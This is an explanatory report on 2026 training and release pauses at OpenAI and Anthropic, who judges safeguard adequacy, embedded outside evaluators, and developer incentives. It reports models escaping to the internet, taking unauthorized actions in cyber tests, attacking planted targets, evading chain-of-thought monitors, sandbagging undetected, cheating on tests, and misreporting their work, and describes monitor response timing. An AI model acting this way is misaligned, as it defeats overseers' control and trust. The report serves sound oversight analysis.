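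Because of the finding about Astra, OpenAI required its highest level of security for all work with the model and for other cyber-related work. It extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including everyday use by staff. It also had to show before releasing Astra that its safeguards were adequate for a Critical model.

The incident and OpenAI's work on higher training standards probably both delayed the largest run. OpenAI first paused the run after the incident, then held it back longer while it set those standards for the next versions of Astra.

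OpenAI would therefore have paused some training in the summer of 2026 even if Astra had been harmless. Attributing the whole slowdown to the capability threshold exaggerates what the framework achieved. Without the incident, OpenAI would still have had to secure Astra's development, but would have known less about which defenses were weak.

### What OpenAI required before resuming

Most of the new requirements concerned containment. Jobs that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation, and OpenAI designed its network controls so that a single break-in would not open a path to the internet or to other internal systems. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. Jobs restarted one at a time, so the halt had no single end date.

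The monitoring system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity for each small piece of text it produces and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. Under the procedures Fortune (2026) described, the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the training run or test. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour after the first detection. For Astra's release, OpenAI added monitors that could stop suspicious activity automatically.

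OpenAI also wanted better evidence about the model's behavior. It took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face incident and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends and can block it from internal use.

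However, one protection had become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to commit sabotage, it sometimes evaded the monitors, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI disclosed this on the day it released the model. It argued that good alignment was its main defense and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. That argument is reasonable, but it means OpenAI was relying on alignment more than before, and on a monitoring method that Astra was better at evading.

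OpenAI published no pass mark for any of this. On August 18 it wrote that the large run would wait for "more evidence of alignment", and ten days later it restarted the run, saying only that the new requirements were in place. It had written those requirements during the hold, so in the terms of the rule, it was still setting R while it was raising P. This gave it a lot of control over when the hold would end. Nothing suggests that it used this control to make the requirements easier. It had never had a Critical model before, so it would have struggled to write all the requirements in advance. A month after the restart, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its training practices.

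Some costs continue after the pause, notably the roughly 20 percent more computing power that monitoring needs. An OpenAI spokesperson said customers would not pay for this directly, according to eWeek, which still expected it to reduce profit margins. OpenAI has not published a figure for the cost of the delayed research.

### A second stop in training and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on September 20, 23 days after it restarted the large run. It gave October 1 as the end of this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as the company's second pause in three months. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. If the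 requirements OpenAI had met by August 28 already covered that model, they failed within a month.

During this second pause, on September 28, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI was abandoning the release and would work on the safety of future models instead.

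GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

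This bar concerned the model's behavior, and OpenAI did not mention a capability threshold. Stronger filters or better security would not have made the model honest, so OpenAI could not end the hold just by adding a missing protection. The case also shows how quickly alignment can worsen between versions. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

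### Anthropic's repairs in spring and summer

Anthropic had been stopping and restarting parts of its work since the spring. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which its models practice. It was creating them faster than it could check them for faults, such as ways for a model to earn a high score by cheating. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Each had to be fixed and certified again before it could be used in another training run.

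Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another effort that began at about the same time. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria, but setting them in advance made it harder for a team to declare itself finished when it got tired of the work.

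More pauses came after Claude models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported these actions in July and August. Anthropic paused outside organizations' cyber tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Before resuming its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects a model's attempt to escape, blocks the action before it runs and ends the task. It moved its riskiest tests to better-isolated systems. It asked outside testers to keep internet access off by default, check that setting before every test, and monitor the model continuously. By August 31 most of the work had resumed, but some training environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

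Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. The incidents showed a weakness in that position, because the rules did not prevent them and Anthropic had to decide on the pauses separately. Anthropic conceded that it had mostly relied on a single layer of defense in these tests, and that its security drive in the spring had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organizations.

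### The holds Anthropic disclosed on November 30

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further delays in an essay on November 30. The company had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. It had also limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. It had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

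Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also applies the six-week figure to the release delay, but Amodei gave that figure only for pre-training and gave no end date for the limits on release and internal use. The January date can also move later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress.

Anthropic delayed training to give itself time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Unlike pausing a half-finished run, delaying the start leaves no new weights to steal in the meantime. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that make its models more capable, and kept its existing products available.

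No written rule appears to have required this delay. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its general commitment to pause. Its July policy still promises delays for models that can automate AI research, in two situations that depend on competitors, but Amodei did not invoke it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and wrote that it had acted "proactively", and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The standard was also new, as Anthropic had recently decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time.

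The hold on releases is closer to a pause conditioned on safeguards. Anthropic judged that its models had become too capable for its classifiers, stopped general release, and made better classifiers the condition for resuming. But its published policy on biological and chemical weapons requires only that classifiers be at least as good as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and Amodei did not say that the current ones had fallen below that level, so Anthropic may well have applied a stricter standard than its published one.

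### How much six weeks matters

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

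The two men are measuring different things. Anthropic's next model may reach customers six weeks late, which could cost it sales. But its researchers keep working on better methods, so later models may arrive almost on schedule. If Lifland is right, almost all of the delay's value comes from the security and alignment work that Anthropic does during it. He expects more from another experiment that Amodei announced, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. He predicts that if the company kept this up throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks.

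Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had completed a record stock offering less than two weeks earlier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay. One morning's prices are weak evidence of what a pause would cost, especially one that lasts for months.

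It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done otherwise. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage about the delay on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training some models and be moving its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover, somebody inside the company would probably expose it. The transfer of staff is some evidence that the delay is real, because Anthropic would not have needed it in an ordinary gap between training runs.

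### The holds compared

| Hold | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra | Possible Critical ability in cybersecurity | Release, and internal work below the new security standard | 27 days from finding to release | Stricter security for each job; adequate safeguards for release |
| OpenAI, summer training | Mainly the Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Secure systems, wider monitoring, more evidence of alignment |
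| OpenAI, September training | A model's unauthorized internet access | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Release | Permanent | None |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorized actions during tests | Cyber tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for most training | Automatic blocking, better isolation, reviews |
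| Anthropic, general release | Classifiers below its own standard | Release of new frontier models | No end date given | Better classifiers |
| Anthropic, internal use | Unfinished testing and controls | Full staff use of one model | No dates given | More testing, better monitoring and controls |
| Anthropic, pre-training | A new, higher standard | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |

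In every case, the developer assessed itself. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, Amodei did not name a person or committee that would decide whether January's progress was good enough.

Outsiders had a smaller role. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test Astra's capabilities, and it brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic arranged for METR to review Anthropic's own incidents, and by November evaluators from METR and other organizations were working inside the company. These outsiders could find problems the companies had missed and make it harder for a company to keep up a false account of a pause. Neither company said it needed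 their approval to resume work.

### Willingness to pause and a duty to pause

Both companies stopped valuable work while competing closely with each other, and OpenAI gave up a model it was about to launch. This is good evidence against the claim that a leading developer will never slow down voluntarily. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a company can withhold a model for reasons that no capability threshold covers.

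But the circumstances made pausing unusually attractive. Several companies' models had recently broken into real systems, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow development. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of that letter. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, without slowing so much that customers left. A company that pauses under such pressure may be less willing to pause once public attention has moved on.

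Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". The summer and autumn holds support his criticism, because an outsider who had read both companies' policies could have predicted that OpenAI would restrict work on a possibly Critical model, but not that it would abandon GPT-6.1 Astra or that Anthropic would delay pre-training.

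None of these cases tests whether a written rule can stop a company that wants to continue. OpenAI's framework probably influenced what it did with Astra, but its leaders also had their own reasons for caution after the Hugging Face incident, and the necessary work took only weeks. A rule is harder to keep when the pause has no end in sight, competitors are catching up, and the company's leaders think the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic changed its rule in February when it faced that prospect.

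## Who judges whether the safeguards are adequate

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or shares the final decision on whether a model's safeguards are adequate. The chief executive is also accountable for the sales and research time that would be lost in a pause. Other employees gather evidence and give advice, and board members can intervene. Outside experts saw much more of this process in 2026 than before, and some publicly disagreed with the companies. However, their published terms did not let them stop a release or a training run.

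### One decision at each company

When OpenAI wants to release a model that has reached a capability threshold, its staff write two reports under the company's 2025 framework, one on what the model can do and one on its safeguards. The safeguards report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that it works, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. Under the framework, the group should keep further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

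The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without consulting it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

Anthropic makes its main assessments in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report's assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They then send their decision, the report and colleagues' criticism of the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

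| Role | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the assessment | Staff | Staff with expertise in each danger |
| Criticizes or recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, and usually some outside experts |
| Decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can overrule | The board | No one named for ordinary reports |
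| Changes the policy | Chief executive or a designee, after the group's advice | The board, after consulting the Trust |

Anthropic's board and Trust must approve a report in advance only if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's models add little danger because competitors' models pose the same danger anyway. Anthropic's board presumably has a board's usual authority over executives, but OpenAI's framework is more explicit that directors may reverse a decision. Anthropic is stricter about changes to the policy itself, which still need the board's approval.

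### When the person who pays also decides

A chief executive who orders a pause can expect lost revenue and impatient investors, but if the safeguards fail, most of the victims will probably be people outside the company. This is a reason to have someone else check whether the safeguards are adequate, though it doesn't mean that executives will judge dishonestly. Karnofsky felt this commercial pressure at Anthropic and still thought the company's decisions were reasonable.

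Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to use their discretion to change or otherwise get around a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold when it technically has not. He would prefer developers to honor their thresholds even when they think a case should not count.

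Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is supposed to provide some of the missing independence, but the officer is an employee, and the policy does not specify who can remove the officer or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, and receives reports that the company has broken it. To offset this, Anthropic lets staff report violations to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

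Employees provide more of a check than these formal roles suggest. At least 200 people at Anthropic receive the complete Risk Report, so many of them would probably notice if the published version were misleading. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations, with limits on sensitive material. Both arrangements work only if an employee is willing to challenge the company.

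### Paid testers and government institutes

Outside testers have examined OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains the usual terms. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI offers all of them payment that doesn't depend on the results. OpenAI also reviews and approves what they publish. In the contract excerpts it released, confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and any work testers produce with them. A tester who thought an unreleased model was too dangerous would therefore need OpenAI's written permission to say so publicly before release, when a warning would be most useful.

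Testers can still influence the company. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as it could, to test whether an attacker could make them reach the High threshold. It asked outsiders to review this work because few organizations could repeat it. OpenAI changed its method in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

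OpenAI has also allowed the publication of unflattering results. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with access to the model's raw chain of thought and to a version without the usual restrictions. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, so its estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's summary. They approved it with the cheating finding included, but readers cannot know whether OpenAI would have approved a more damaging one.

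OpenAI also works with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AISI. Both have had good access to some safeguards, and AISI has published unwelcome findings about several companies' protections. The institutes are more independent than most private testers because they do not need the companies' money. But neither company's policy gives them a vote on whether a model is safe enough, though regulators' legal powers are separate from these policies.

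### Checking the procedure or the judgment

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewer might confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report and that the board received it promptly. The reviewer does not assess whether the report was accurate, so Anthropic could pass the review while badly underestimating a danger. The policy also does not commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

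Procedural review is easier because it needs little expertise in AI, and two competent reviewers would probably reach the same answer. It can also catch serious failures, such as an executive approving a model without the required assessment. But a reviewer who checks only the company's procedures and arguments can miss a problem. To find the gap in Anthropic's filtering of contractors' conversations, for example, someone would have had to check whether the classifiers were running.

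External reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports assess whether a report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with its main claims, and whether Anthropic was justified in withholding parts of it from the public. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They cannot disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

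External review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed that threshold. A report about a model that helps make biological weapons would not require external review unless the Trust asked for it.

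The rules on conflicts of interest are fairly strict. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at the company. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

The timing of the reviews is less helpful. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

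### What happened when reviewers disagreed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and twice in early 2026 Anthropic revised a document during the review. In one case, METR (2026) reviewed a February 11 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version it received on March 3.

The other case involved a clear disagreement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The reviewers had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of their questions. Anthropic planned to change the public report, and METR (2026) promised another review if the final wording materially affected its opinion. METR published its original review alongside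 the updated one so readers could see what had changed, but it could not require Anthropic to change any safeguards.

A third disagreement was over whether Anthropic was close to a threshold or already past it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

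In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That matters even if the risk was low, because a similar judgment about whether progress has doubled determines when external review becomes compulsory and when Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development could apply.

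METR published this review on November 5, nearly four months after the date the report covered. A review that late can correct the public record and improve the next report, but it can do little to affect the decision to use or release those models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the kind of access employees have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught that incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors a model and responds to warnings, which outsiders cannot learn by testing the model alone.

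Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

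METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's concern was that the information could help other developers speed up. This is a reasonable concern, since spreading methods for faster AI research could increase the danger METR was studying. Readers still have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, although METR's agreement let it tell them which important evidence was missing.

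In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced employee-like access for a METR team and reported that it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary:

| Evaluator | Access | Subject | Limits on publication or scope |
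|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with internal tools and company equipment | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI must confirm what employees tell Apollo, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
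| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model, test results and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected tests | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models | Monitoring and correcting training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

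*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasized that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasized that Anthropic kept the power to redact. Under both conditions, an evaluator may be free to publish a warning but not the evidence that would persuade people to believe it.

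OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal models, which is particularly restrictive for judging a pause. If it found that an unreleased model was unsafe, it could not publish that finding while OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model.

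Transluce has the unusual right to send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to take disputes there. Under the 2025 framework, the board could reverse management's decision. This gives an outsider who can see the evidence a direct route to people who may be able to act on it, although they are free to ignore the advice.

Critics objected that OpenAI had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet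 for this kind of evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the program fell short of the September promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An evaluator that a lab might want to buy has a different relationship with that lab than a nonprofit does, even after the evaluator has refused.

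### Companies grading their own work

The main objection to all these arrangements is that developers still choose the judges, control their access, and make the decision. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also questions its independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. He thinks many of METR's staff would have to step aside if they were accountants auditing Anthropic.

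Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for Risk Report reviewers cover some of the relationships Gyges has in mind, such as living together or dating, but not friendship or a shared office. His point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's permission. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict with the company.

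The companies' defenders have three replies. The first is that few people outside the leading developers know how to judge these systems. METR works at both companies, which suggests that qualified evaluators are scarce. Lack of money is probably not the main cause, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Evaluators also learn by doing the work, so companies can ease the shortage by giving more of them access.

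Another objection to outside judges is that anyone with full access can leak secrets or be hacked. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. This risk is a good reason for careful vetting and secure workplaces, but a weaker reason to deny outsiders a say in the decision, because a judge can order a halt based on secret evidence without publishing it.

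Finally, auditing AI developers is a new practice. Anthropic's policy describes its external reviews as an experiment because no established organizations or procedures exist for them. That was plainly true a few years ago, when reviewers had to rely on whatever a company chose to send. Since then, METR has gone from relying on written answers and interviews in a 2025 pilot to spending months working inside Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed four developers together, using their best internal models. Transluce plans to report its working conditions under AEF-1, a published standard. The methods are still immature, but outsiders can now use them to find errors.

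A stronger argument for leaving decisions with companies, at least for now, is that outside evaluators can be wrong too. When a policy has no clear pass mark, giving an evaluator a veto replaces the company's opinion with one that may be less biased but also less informed.

### What a judge with the power to halt would need

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. A judge who could order a halt would need all of this guaranteed in a way the developer could not revoke, probably by law or a binding contract. The judge would also need a written standard, so that developers would know in advance what would pass.

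The staffing looks manageable. METR's assessment of one danger at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, assessing four dangers at each of five developers twice a year would take about 1,100 person-weeks for the 40 assessments, or 24 people working 46 weeks a year. Technical tests of safeguards and security would require many more people, but the total would still be small compared with the workforces of the companies under review.

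The judge would have to see the evidence early enough to assess it before the release decision. An assessment that takes eleven weeks is little use if a company plans to release its model in four. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens if the judge has not finished by the planned release date. If the release may go ahead, a developer gains by handing over its evidence slowly, but if it must wait, a slow or understaffed judge can hold up a safe model. Counting the judge's deadline from the day the developer delivers a complete set of evidence would reduce both problems, although the two sides could still argue over what counts as complete.

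A single yes-or-no decision would be too crude for internal work, because a company may restart its training jobs one by one, as OpenAI did in August 2026. A judge could approve the general requirements, then inspect a sample of jobs and use company logs to confirm that the others had stopped.

An independent judge could also be biased, but in the opposite direction from the developer. A company loses money during a pause, which tempts it to stop too late. An outside judge would be blamed for a catastrophe but would get little blame for delaying a useful product by a year, so it might stop work too readily. Requiring the judge to publish its reasons and letting the developer appeal would help correct this. If the appeal concerns the risk that a model will be stolen or escape, the halt should probably stay in force until the appeal is decided, because later safeguards cannot undo either.

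## How the rule changes what developers test and build

A developer can avoid a safeguard-conditioned pause by finishing its protections before its model becomes dangerous, as the rule's designers intended, or by never concluding that the model is dangerous. To avoid that conclusion, it might run fewer tests, interpret unclear results in its own favor, or set a threshold that models rarely reach. An outside judge can do little about this if nobody has run the tests that would reveal the danger.

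### The reward for building early

Suppose a pause costs a developer $100 million a week and lasts until the protections are ready. Finishing them a week sooner saves $100 million, whereas it would save nothing under a moratorium with a fixed end date. If the developer thinks there is only an even chance that its model will cross the threshold, finishing a week sooner still saves $50 million on average.

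Amodei used similar reasoning in November 2026 to compare two ways of slowing AI: limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and blocking the training and release of new models that lack matching safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei was open to both but preferred the second because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. A limit on computing power would restrict a company with excellent safeguards as tightly as one with none.

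Customers alone may not provide enough of this incentive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. But the supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value its safety work creates for others. If it cannot sell the model until its protections are ready, it has a stronger reason to build them.

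The main evidence that the rule changes what developers build comes from Anthropic. In 2023, the company hoped its policy would act as an "internal forcing function", leading staff to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the policy had done this for ASL-3. The company had developed its classifiers to comply, and it considered the burden on its operations reasonable.

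Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks about weapons without something very much like the policy. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that other platforms offering Claude applied the same rules. These people worked in different departments, had other priorities, and sometimes disagreed about what was dangerous. A declared company goal gave them a reason to cooperate, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many of their departments.

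This account of how a rule can change a company is believable, but it comes from people who helped write or run the policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the result was worth the effort. OpenAI had biological safeguards running before it treated any model as High, which is at least consistent with a rule having the same effect there.

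### Where the pressure came from

Karnofsky thinks the pressure came mainly from everyone knowing that Anthropic's leaders had publicly committed to the goal, rather than from the threat of a pause. Missing the goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in their performance reviews. He admits that this is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training.

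Anthropic's published safeguards report had a similar effect. When someone proposed loosening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. The company could still make the change, but it needed a reason it was willing to publish.

Competition for staff can also encourage companies to adopt safeguards. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He finds that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice just to seem like a good fit at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies. Candidates can also see published policies more easily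 than server security, so this pressure probably does more to promote visible safeguards.

These incentives work best when the goal is difficult but possible. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a faster time by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for a world record. The ASL-3 misuse protections were an achievable goal, but he thought ASL-4 was far out of reach.

The cost of a long pause helps explain the difference. If a pause costs $100 million a week, finishing the required work a week sooner saves $100 million, whether the pause would last six weeks or three years. A finding that the model is below the threshold avoids the whole pause, which saves $600 million if it would have lasted six weeks and more than $15 billion if it would have lasted three years. The longer the expected pause, the more a developer gains from a favorable finding.

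### The cost of finding danger

Karnofsky's account of preparing for ASL-4 fits this calculation. He felt pressure both to conclude that models were below the threshold and to declare that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He thought that announcing that a model had crossed the threshold could be extremely damaging to Anthropic and do the public little good. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for rewriting its policy, and note that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

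Anthropic also acknowledged that it could have kept the pause commitment and defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Because it had deliberately left those levels largely undefined, outsiders would have had no earlier standard to prove that an easy definition was a retreat.

Unclear evidence makes it easier for these pressures to affect a company's judgment. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests the company could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. An honest assessor could conclude from this evidence that the risk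 was low or that it was high, and the company would lose much less money if the assessor concluded it was low.

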